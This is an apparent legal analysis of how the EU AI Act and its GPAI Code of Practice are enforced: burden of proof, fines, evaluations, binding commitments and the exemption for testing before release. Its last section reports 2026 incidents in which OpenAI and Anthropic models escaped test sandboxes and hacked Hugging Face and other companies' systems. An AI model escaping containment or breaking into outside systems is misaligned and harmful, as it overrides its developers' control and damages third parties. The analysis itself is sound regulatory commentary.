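The commitment in the Copyright chapter both restates a legal duty and adds detail to it. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories commit to "drawing up, keeping up-to-date and implementing" the copyright policy that Article 53(1)(c) requires, which must respect rights holders' opt-outs. Measure 1.3 adds that crawlers must follow robots.txt, as specified in the RFC 9309 standard, and other widely recognised machine-readable opt-outs.

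If a signatory tells its crawler to ignore robots.txt, the Commission would have strong evidence of an infringement. The company could hardly claim to have a policy of respecting opt-outs while deliberately ignoring the most common way of expressing them. A software fault that made the crawler miss opt-outs on a few websites for a day would be much weaker evidence. The company would have departed from the Code, but Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy, and a good policy does not prevent every mistake. The Commission would probably want to know how quickly the company noticed the fault and what it did with the data it had wrongly collected.

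The Act might also require companies to do more than follow robots.txt. Article 53(1)(c) refers to "state-of-the-art technologies" for identifying opt-outs, so a company could follow the formats in the Code and still miss an opt-out that current technology would have found. xAI has the same duty, although it did not sign the Code's Copyright chapter. A crawler log showing ignored opt-outs would therefore also be evidence of an infringement by xAI, even though xAI did not make the chapter's commitments.

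### Who has to prove what

The Act appears to place a burden of proof on both providers and the Commission. Providers that follow neither a code nor a harmonised standard have to show that they comply in another way. Under Article 101, as reproduced by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider infringed the Act intentionally or negligently.

These rules can be read as covering two stages. During supervision, a company has to explain how it complies, and the AI Office can assess its explanation. To impose a fine, the Commission has to prove the infringement. A company's failure to explain how it complies may count against it, but would not automatically prove that its cybersecurity was inadequate or that it had failed to assess a risk.

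The procedure for fines supports this reading. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, and the company has at least 21 days to submit evidence and a written response of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Article 8(5) allows the Commission to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement", which implies that the Commission must prove the infringement.

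The Court of Justice takes a similar approach in competition law. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, it held that the Commission bears the burden of proof, but that some evidence requires an explanation from the company. If the company does not give one, the Commission may have met that burden. The Court has not yet applied this approach to the AI Act, but the approach would suit broken commitments well.

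The Code requires signatories to encrypt unreleased model parameters when they store or move them. If the Commission found unencrypted copies, it could reasonably ask the signatory how it had protected the parameters. A signatory with no answer would probably lose. If the signatory described other protections that it considered effective, the Commission would have to show why they were inadequate, and could not rely on the broken commitment alone.

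The Commission needs less evidence to order interim measures than to impose a fine. It can order them before opening proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, and it needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning one that appears justified on an initial examination. A clear breach of a detailed safety commitment could be enough for interim measures but not for a fine.

Many disputes may never require a formal decision on proof. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical compliance dialogues with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. A signatory would probably have its first chance to explain a departure from the Code in these dialogues.

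### Meeting the duty in another way

A signatory that departs from a measure can defend itself by showing that it met the Act's duty by other means. In their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting say the chapter specifies "a way of complying", which allows for other ways.

A company that departs from a listed security measure may not have broken the Code, because Measure 6.2 allows signatories to replace many of these measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective. For example, the Code calls for stored model parameters to be encrypted with at least 256-bit security and for the keys to be kept on a Trusted Platform Module, a secure chip. A company that kept its keys on a different secure device could still meet the objective of preventing unauthorised access, but it would have to explain the substitution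 in its Model Report.

Other measures do not offer this choice as clearly, so a company that departs from them has to rely on the Act. The Code's recitals give the company some support, since they encourage alternative methods that achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. But this encouragement does not excuse the company from a specific commitment. It may have to accept that it broke the Code and argue that it still complied with Article 53 or 55 of the Act.

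A signatory could make that argument with the gap analysis that the Guidelines suggest for providers outside the Code, limited to the measures it did not follow. A useful analysis would:

- identify the measure and the duty in the Act that it supports
- describe what the company did instead, and when
- provide evidence that this met the duty, such as test results or an outside security review
- explain any remaining difference from the Code and why it does not matter.

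In the external evaluation example, the company could describe its own testers' qualifications, their access to the model and the time they spent on each risk. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If the company's testers had only three days, the analysis would reveal a second weakness without resolving the first.

A gap analysis is more convincing if the company wrote it when it made the decision. Measure 10.1 already requires signatories to keep records of key decisions and of their reasons for relying on particular methods, so they should have most of the material. An analysis that lawyers prepare after receiving preliminary findings may still be correct, but the Commission will want evidence that the company used the alternative at the time.

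The defence that a company met its duty by another method works best where the Act requires a result, such as adequate cybersecurity, and leaves the method open. It helps little with a serious incident report that was unduly late, because promptness is part of the duty itself. The company would need a good reason for the delay.

### Intention and negligence

The Commission must find intention or negligence before it can impose a fine, but the Act defines neither term. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about fines under EU data protection law, the Court of Justice held that a company acts intentionally or negligently if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. This applies even if the company did not know that it was breaking the particular law, or its management did not know about the conduct.

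If the Court interprets Article 101 in the same way, a signed commitment will make it harder for a company to claim ignorance; a signatory to the Safety and Security chapter, for example, cannot easily claim it did not know it had to report a death caused by its model. If its managers knew about the death and postponed the report until after a product launch, the Commission would have good evidence of intention. If nobody reported the death because nobody was responsible for reporting it, that would look like negligence, particularly since Measure 8.1 requires signatories to put someone in charge of responding to serious incidents.

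The Code may also help to show what a careful company would have done. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Safety and Security chapter as "a minimum standard of practice". The Commission could also use the chapter as a benchmark for non-signatories, because it is public. A signatory would have more trouble arguing that the measures were impractical, however, because it agreed to them.

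Intending to depart from the Code is different from intending to infringe the Act. A company might deliberately choose a different security measure because its engineers believe it is better. If they are wrong, the company may have infringed Article 55(1)(d), but a careful record of their reasoning would count against a finding of intention and perhaps of negligence. Deliberately refusing to publish a summary under Measure 10.2 would not be an intentional infringement if the Act did not require publication.

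Following the Code can also help a signatory on this point, because it would be good evidence of care. If a company follows a measure and the Commission later decides that the Act required more, the company can argue that it was reasonable to rely on a code the Commission had assessed as adequate.

### The company's own documents as evidence

Signatories create much of the evidence that the Commission could use against them. Their Frameworks describe what they plan to do about systemic risks, and their Model Reports describe what they did. Comparing the two could reveal an infringement without any outside investigation.

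Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers, and their Frameworks must describe the safeguards needed at each tier. Suppose a company's Framework requires stronger protection against theft once a model can give substantial help with cyberattacks. Its Model Report shows that a new model has reached that tier, but the company releases the model with the old protection. The Commission could use the company's own judgement as evidence that its security was inadequate. The company would have to explain why it had changed its mind, preferably with a record from before the release.

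Model Reports must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification for accepting the risks would no longer be valid. If one of these conditions occurs and the company does nothing, it will struggle to argue that it could not have known about the problem. The reports include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check some of the company's conclusions itself.

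Measure 1.3 requires signatories to assess their Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe they are not following it. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the Framework and the reasons for them. Signatories do not have to send the assessment to the AI Office automatically, but Measure 10.1 requires them to keep records that show their adherence and to give these to the Office on request. An assessment that lists the same failure two years in a row would be useful evidence of negligence.

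The confidentiality rules in Article 78 protect trade secrets in the documents that signatories hand over under the Code, but do not prevent the Commission from using those documents in its own case. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could demand existing documents even if they helped to prove an infringement, but could not force a company to give answers that amounted to admitting one. Signatories' documents are unlikely to have more protection than documents the Commission can demand.

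This could discourage companies from being candid, or lead them to write Frameworks that promise as little as possible. The Code limits the second problem by requiring Frameworks to be state-of-the-art and risk tiers to be measurable. The Commission could also limit it by distinguishing between a company's own ambitions and its legal duties. For example, a company that promises better security than Article 55(1)(d) requires and only partly delivers it has broken its commitment under Measure 1.2 to implement its Framework, but its security may still be adequate under the Act.

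## What can the Commission do about a breach, and how large can the fine be?

The Commission can question a signatory, test its model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has the same powers over companies that never signed the Code. It cannot order a company to keep a commitment just because it is in the Code, but it can fine a signatory for giving false answers about a broken commitment or for refusing to fix the underlying problem.

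The steps below are in the order the Commission would probably take them. It does not have to take them all, and under Article 5(2) of the Procedural Regulation it can request information, test models and require measures before opening formal proceedings.

### Informal contact and requests for information

The AI Office plans to begin informally. In paragraph 102 of the Guidelines, the European Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages providers to stay in contact while they train their models. A signatory that has missed a commitment can use this stage to explain why and agree on a date to fix the problem. The Commission cannot fine a company just for not answering an informal question, because Article 101(1)(b) allows fines for failing to respond only after a request under Article 91.

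The European Commission's *Article 91* contains the text of that power. The Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. Before sending a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the company about how it complies. The company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains responsible for any mistakes.

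The Commission can probably ask about adherence to the Code too, since a signatory relies on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A false answer would then be a separate infringement. If a signatory skipped the external evaluation but told the Commission that an outside firm had evaluated the model, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without proving that the signatory's own testing was inadequate. Negligence is enough, so the signatory could also be fined if an employee carelessly copied the statement from an old draft of the Model Report.

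Companies have only a limited right to stay silent. Under *Orkem*, the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement. But breaking the Code is not an infringement, so a signatory would struggle to refuse a question about whether it followed a particular measure. It would have a better argument where the commitment repeats the Act almost word for word, as with reporting serious incidents, because admitting it broke the commitment would come close to admitting it broke the Act.

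The AI Act is stricter about information requests than the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Under Article 74 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can fine a platform for not replying only if it made the request by formal decision. Fines for such failures are capped at 1% of turnover, compared with 6% for infringing the DSA itself. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such requirement and sets the same ceiling for all four grounds. In principle, a misleading answer could be fined as heavily as inadequate cybersecurity, although the fine must be proportionate.

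### Evaluating the model

If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows it to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports its work. The AI Office does not have to request information before this second kind of evaluation.

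Under Article 2 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission can require far more access than a customer has. This includes source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, so that the company would find it harder to see what they were testing.

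A signatory that denies the Commission access to its model risks a fine under Article 101(1)(d). An external evaluation under the Code would be no defence, because Article 92 makes no exception for models that others have already tested. Partial access may not be enough, since the Procedural Regulation prohibits technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation".

It is uncertain how often the AI Office will use this power. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the Office understaffed for its task and qualified evaluators even scarcer. The paper cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

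Independence rules could further shrink the pool of evaluators. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It does not have to reject everyone with such a contract, which is probably a good thing because working for providers is one of the main ways to gain experience testing these models.

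### Requiring changes or withdrawal

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three types of measure where "necessary and appropriate":

- (a) steps to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there
- (b) measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
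- (c) restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

These requests are closer to orders, since a company that refuses one risks a fine under Article 101(1)(c). Breaking a Code commitment can therefore also lead to a separate infringement. For instance, if a signatory's crawler keeps ignoring robots.txt, the Commission could request changes to the company's copyright policy and fine it for refusing. The Commission would have to base the request on Article 53, not the Code. It could insist on an effective way of respecting opt-outs, but probably not on the Code's method if the company had another that worked as well.

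Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which leaves a gap for the Safety and Security chapter. For example, if a signatory repeatedly reports serious incidents late, the Commission cannot use point (a) to request a better reporting process. Point (b) requires an evaluation of the model, which is a poor way to investigate late reports. The Commission could still fine the company for infringing Article 55(1)(c), or use the threat of a fine to persuade it to change the process.

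Recital 164 suggests that the legislators did not intend this gap, because it describes requests for measures as a way to enforce providers' obligations in general (Springlex, *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model*). But a recital cannot add Article 55 to a list that omits it, especially when refusing a request can lead to a fine.

Withdrawing a model is the most severe measure, yet point (c) sets no conditions beyond the general test that the measure be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, it would let the Commission recall a model without evaluating it first. Proportionality makes that very unlikely for a minor breach of the Code, such as a missing summary. The Commission would have a better case if a company had released a model knowing that an important safeguard did not work. Even then, a recall would have little effect if people had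 already downloaded the model's weights.

The Commission normally has to hear a provider before requiring a measure. Article 94 gives providers the rights in Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. The Commission must state the exact grounds for its measure, tell the provider how to challenge it, and allow at least ten working days for comments unless the matter is too urgent.

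### Interim measures

In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This power has a weaker legal basis than its other powers. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, and the Commission gave itself the power in Article 5(3) of the Procedural Regulation, an implementing act that was supposed to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. A company could argue that blocking a model goes well beyond such arrangements.

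The Commission could argue that Article 93(1)(c) of the AI Act already lets it restrict a model's availability, so the Procedural Regulation only adds a procedure for urgent cases. The Commission would be wise to cite Article 93 in any interim order, because Article 101 of the AI Act, unlike Article 74 of the DSA, does not expressly allow fines for disobeying interim measures. If the order was also a measure under Article 93, the Commission could fine a company that ignored it.

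### From formal proceedings to the Court of Justice

The Commission opens proceedings when it is considering a fine, but opening them does not establish that the company infringed the Act. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had only sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and begun assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

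After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in the draft rules, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The company can request an extension before the deadline, but the Commission may refuse if the delay would harm its investigation, and can ignore late submissions. The Procedural Regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, so a signatory must make its whole defence in writing, including any explanation of how it met the Act's duties without following the Code.

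The company can also see documents from the Commission's file, but only after it receives the preliminary findings, and only those the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Under Article 8, a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted, but they cannot share its contents with the company. Neither they nor the company can see the Commission's internal documents.

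If the Commission compared a signatory's safeguards with a competitor's in a dispute about the Code, these restrictions might prevent the engineers best placed to challenge the comparison from ever seeing the competitor's documents. The outside experts would have only a week to ask for a version without secrets that they could show the company.

The Commission then adopts a decision either to fine the company or to close the case. It can reopen a closed case if, for example, the company gave it misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

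A company can challenge a fine before the EU courts, starting with the General Court. Under Article 101(5), these courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so an appeal carries some risk. The company can also challenge other binding decisions, such as an order to give access to a model, but the courts then review only whether the decision was lawful.

The whole process could take years. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's rules taking effect, and then against other large platforms. It issued the first DSA fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025, about two years after opening that case.

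### Commitments that the Commission makes binding

During the structured dialogue under Article 93, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can then make that commitment binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Despite the shared name, these commitments are very different from those in the Code of Practice.

| | Code commitment | Binding commitment under Article 93(3) |
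|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Any provider that signs the chapter | A provider of a systemic-risk model |
| What it covers | Documentation, copyright or systemic risk | Measures to reduce a systemic risk |
| What puts it into effect | The company's signature | A Commission decision |
| What the company gains | A way to demonstrate compliance | An end to the Commission's action |
| Whether the company can leave | Yes, at any time | The Act gives no right to withdraw |

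A voluntary commitment under the Code can become legally binding. For example, a signatory that had skipped an external evaluation could offer to have one done within three months, and the Commission could make that offer binding by decision. The company would then have to have the evaluation done even if it later withdrew from the Code. A signatory accused of ignoring copyright opt-outs could not make the same kind of deal, because Article 93(3) covers only systemic risks.

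If a company breaks a binding commitment, Article 6(2) of the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings it closed. If the Commission accepted the commitment before opening any proceedings, it could open them for the first time. It is less clear whether the Commission could fine the company for breaking the commitment alone, without proving another infringement.

Christoph compares Article 93(3) to the commitments procedure in EU competition law, under which the Commission can fine a company for breaching a binding commitment. In 2013, the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for not offering some Windows users the choice of web browsers it had promised in such a commitment. The Commission did not have to prove that Microsoft had broken competition law itself. But the regulation on competition procedure expressly lists breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a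 fine.

Several other EU laws also include this ground. Article 74 of the DSA lists it separately from infringing the DSA's provisions. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, does the same in Article 30, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 20 - 43)*. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act added this ground for AI systems supervised by the AI Office, but Article 101 of the Act does not contain it.

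The Commission could make two arguments that the breach falls under the existing grounds for a fine, but neither is convincing. The first is that a company that breaks a binding commitment infringes Article 93(3), which is a provision of the Act. However, Article 93(3) gives the Commission a power and imposes no duty on companies. The second is that the company fails to comply with a "measure requested under Article 93". But companies offer commitments themselves, rather than having the Commission request them, and the Procedural Regulation lists requested measures and binding commitments separately among the reasons for reopening a case.

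Under the AI Act's current wording, a court would probably overturn a fine imposed only for breaking a commitment. The Commission's best argument for such a fine is that a binding commitment would be of little use if a company could break it without being punished, but the Commission has other ways to respond. It could reopen the case, request the promised measure under Article 93(1)(b) if an evaluation supports it, and fine the company for refusing. It could also prove that the company infringed Article 55.

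### The ceiling

The fine cannot exceed 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for providers with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for larger providers.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025. Three percent of that is just over $12 billion, or more than €10 billion at 2025 exchange rates. Christoph gave a lower estimate of over €9 billion. The table compares Alphabet with a hypothetical small provider.

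| Provider | Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small provider (hypothetical) | €20 million | €600,000 | €15 million |
| Provider at the meeting point | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Alphabet, 2025 | About €350 billion | More than €10 billion | More than €10 billion |

The ceiling is much harsher for the small provider, at 75% of a year's turnover. The Act is gentler on small companies elsewhere. Article 99(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), caps fines on small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two amounts. The 2026 amendments extended most of that protection to slightly larger companies (small mid-caps). But the protection covers only fines "referred to in this Article", which national authorities impose, and Article 101 has no equivalent. A small provider of a general-purpose model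 has to rely on proportionality, which would make a fine anywhere near €15 million hard to justify.

The figure for Alphabet assumes that the ceiling is based on the whole group's turnover. Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers", and a provider may be only one company within a group. In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the Court of Justice used the turnover of the whole economic unit for data protection fines, but data protection law refers to "undertakings", which competition law already defines as the whole economic unit. The Commission would probably take the same approach under the AI Act, since a group could otherwise lower its ceiling by having a small subsidiary release its models. A large company could still argue that only the provider's own turnover counts, because Article 101 doesn't say "undertakings".

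Article 101 also leaves open whether the ceiling applies once per case or separately to each infringement. For example, a signatory might both infringe Article 55 and mislead the Commission about it. In competition law, the courts apply the ceiling separately to each infringement. The same approach here would allow the total fine to exceed 3%, though proportionality would again limit it.

The Commission cannot add a daily penalty to make a company comply faster. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it describes how to set the amount, and the Procedural Regulation repeats the term, but neither creates a power to impose one. The mention in Article 101 looks like a leftover from another law or an earlier draft. Under the DSA, by contrast, the Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to keep a binding commitment (text reproduced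 by Prighter).

### Can a broken commitment raise the fine?

Article 101 sets no starting amount or formula for the fine. It requires the Commission to take into account commitments "made" in codes of practice, but under paragraph 96 of the Guidelines, commitments may count as mitigation only if they are "implemented" in line with a code.

The difference between "made" and "implemented" matters to a company that has broken its promises, because under the Guidelines a signatory can earn a reduction only if it has done at least some of what it promised. When the Commission published the first list of signatories, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect smaller fines, which is true only of those that meet this condition.

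A company that kept most of its commitments could still ask for a reduction, but the commitments it kept would probably have to be relevant to the infringement. Good cybersecurity, for example, is weak evidence that a company respected copyright opt-outs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it would have trouble using its compliance with that chapter to reduce a fine for an inadequate copyright policy.

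It is less clear whether a broken commitment could increase the fine. The wording of Article 101 allows it, because the Commission could take a commitment into account either to raise or to lower a fine. The same sentence covers binding commitments under Article 93(3), and it would be strange if breaking one of those could never count against a company. Paragraph 96 mentions only mitigation but does not rule out an increase.

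The main objection is that an increase would punish companies for signing. If a signatory and a non-signatory reported the same incident equally late, the signatory would pay more because it had promised to do better. Companies would then have a reason not to sign the Code, contrary to the aims of the Act and the Commission. A signatory could also argue that it relied on paragraph 96. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published rules on fines without good reason. But the Commission promises so little in paragraph 96 that this argument would be weak.

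In most cases, a signatory that broke a commitment would probably lose its reduction and pay about as much as a non-signatory. A higher fine would be easier to justify if the company had used the Code to deceive, for example by telling the AI Office or its customers that it had safeguards that did not exist. The Commission could then treat the deception as making the infringement more serious, but it would have to avoid counting the same conduct twice, once in assessing how serious the infringement was and again as a broken commitment.

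## Do Code commitments bind where the Act may not apply, as in testing before release?

A signatory's commitments under the Code cover the testing of a model before release, but most of the AI Act does not. If a company breaks a commitment while testing a model it has never placed on the market, it has broken the Code but has probably not infringed the Act, so the Commission could not fine it. The answer is different if the model is already on the market, and a company that releases a badly tested model may later be held responsible for the testing. The question became practical in summer 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were testing AI agents that hacked into other organisations' systems.

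### Where the Code reaches further than the Act

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a company places the AI model or system on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU law still applies to the excluded work. According to the text in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, the definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. A company can therefore rely on either provision to keep an unreleased model outside Article 55.

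The Code's Safety and Security chapter also covers models before release. Commitments 5, 6 and 9, on safety protections, cybersecurity and serious incidents, apply "along the entire model lifecycle", which the chapter's recitals define to include development before release. Under Commitment 1, signatories also carry out lighter evaluations at set points during development, such as after a certain amount of training. The security measures include sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a model from reaching other systems. The Code lists these as protection against insider threats, including threats from models themselves.

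The Code's use of the Act's terms gives a signatory only a weak argument that an unreleased model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Code either. That reading would leave the recitals' words about development before release with almost no effect.

A signatory that skips the evaluations it promised to carry out during training breaks Commitment 1, but it does not infringe Article 55 if it then abandons the model. If it releases the model without making up for the missing evaluations, Article 55(1)(a) and (b) apply, and the gap is evidence that it put the model on the market without assessing its risks properly. Recital 97 supports this distinction because it preserves the duty to comply once a model is on the market, even though the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for development before release.

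### The incidents and the Commission's questions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web reported that two models were involved, including Sol, OpenAI's flagship. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Commission officials told reporters the next day that both companies had informed the Commission before going public. Both have signed the whole Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after both disclosures.

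The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, but news reports differ on which companies received which questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story in Dunya News, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, with questions about transparency and copyright to follow. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the 30 or more companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and that the safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models.

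Euractiv's version seems more likely because it rests on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, and fits the account of a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

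Virkkunen told Euractiv that the safety questions were about:

- how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- how they act on safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

She later gave the AI Office's scientific panel more detail. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Code covers sandboxes and external evaluators, which Article 55 does not mention. The Commission therefore appears to be using the Code to decide what to ask, including about companies' work before release.

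In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient. That judgement was not a finding that either company had broken the Code or the Act.

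The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, Bot Mutiny wrote, again citing Euronews.

More of the Commission's questions became public in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news service Rapporteur that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Rapporteur described these as additional requests, although they overlap with the October requests Stanciuc describes.

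On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, according to Stanciuc, and has not announced which articles they would concern. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests the investigations would concern Article 55(1)(b).

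### The case for leaving testing out

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said the legislators had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has been put into service.

He is right about "putting into service". The Act defines it as supplying an AI system for its first use, or using it oneself in the EU, for its intended purpose, and losing control of a system is not supplying it.

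The exclusion also has a sensible purpose. Companies need to provoke dangerous behaviour in tests to find it before release, and the Code itself calls for this. If every test that went wrong could lead to a fine, some companies might test less or avoid the most revealing tests. This argument is less persuasive for a test that harms someone else, because a company can look for dangerous behaviour without connecting the model to other people's systems.

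Scannell's argument depends on the models not yet being on the market. If they are not, the argument is strong, and the Commission has to overcome both Article 2(8) and the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

### Effects outside the test

The Commission's first answer is that the Act applies once a test has consequences in the outside world. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, and that the Commission compares such cases to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

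The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but Article 2(8) does not mention effects. The test is whether a model has been placed on the market or put into service, and a model can do a lot of damage without either happening.

The exception for testing in real-world conditions does not fit well when an agent leaves a simulated environment against its developer's wishes. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. This describes a planned trial, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool. A company that knowingly gave a model access to the live internet would come closer to meeting the definition.

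Even a planned real-world test might not make Article 55 apply. The exception for such tests limits only the exclusion in Article 2(8), and the separate definition of a general-purpose AI model would still leave out a model the company was using for development.

The Commission could argue instead that breaking into a stranger's computer is not a "testing activity", so the exclusion does not cover what happens outside the test environment. That reading is reasonable, but the company was still running a test, and Article 55 regulates what companies do. The Commission would also have to persuade a court to read the exclusion narrowly in a case that could end in a fine, where companies are entitled to a clear legal basis.

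### Models already on the market

Article 2(8) covers testing "prior to" release, so it does not protect tests on a model that customers can already use. For OpenAI, this may matter more than any argument about effects. The Next Web describes Sol as the company's flagship, which suggests it was already on sale. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, describes the second model as more capable and unreleased.

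If that is correct, Article 55 applied to Sol during the test, provided OpenAI had placed it on the EU market and it presents systemic risk. The Commission could build its case on Sol alone. OpenAI could reply that the unreleased model caused the escape or most of the damage, and the Commission would then need evidence of what each model did.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's models were on the market. Foo refers to "some" Claude models, and Euronews refers to a recent one. The three break-ins may also have involved different models, in which case the Act could apply to one model and not another.

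The Commission's Guidelines could bring some unreleased models within the Act too. They treat everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training, as one model with one lifecycle. On that view, an unreleased version of a model already on the market is part of that model, so testing it is not testing "prior to" release. The same would probably apply to a copy with its safeguards switched off for a test. But the Guidelines do not bind the courts, and their approach would not bring in an unreleased model from a new pre-training run.

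### What Article 55 says about development

Virkkunen told Reuters that the Act covers the entire lifecycle of AI models, and some of its wording supports this view. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from their models' development, as well as from their release and use. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development or use and, where appropriate, protect the model's cybersecurity throughout its lifecycle. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

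At least one duty under the Act starts before release. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may know this before training ends. The legislators therefore did not treat unreleased models as entirely outside the Act.

None of this overrides Article 2(8), because recitals cannot change an article and the reference to development in Article 55(1)(b) can naturally be read as applying only from release. A provider keeps developing a model after release, and at release it has to consider risks that arose earlier, such as tampering with the training data. The wording helps the Commission most with models already on the market, where OpenAI could not claim that Article 55 covers only what customers do with Sol and not what happens inside the company.

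### Which commitments the incidents touch

The two incidents raise questions under the same five commitments. The table shows the duty that supports each commitment if the model was on the market. The Commission has not found that either company broke any of the five.

| Code commitment | Question for OpenAI and Anthropic | Duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Safety and Security Framework | Did the company assess, before the test, the risk that a model would reach outside systems? | Article 55(1)(b) |
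| 5: safety protections | Did it have safeguards against a model acting outside human control? | Article 55(1)(b) |
| 6: cybersecurity | Did it isolate the test environment properly? | Article 55(1)(d), though this is debatable |
| 8: responsibility for risk | Was someone in charge of watching the test and stopping it? | No separate duty |
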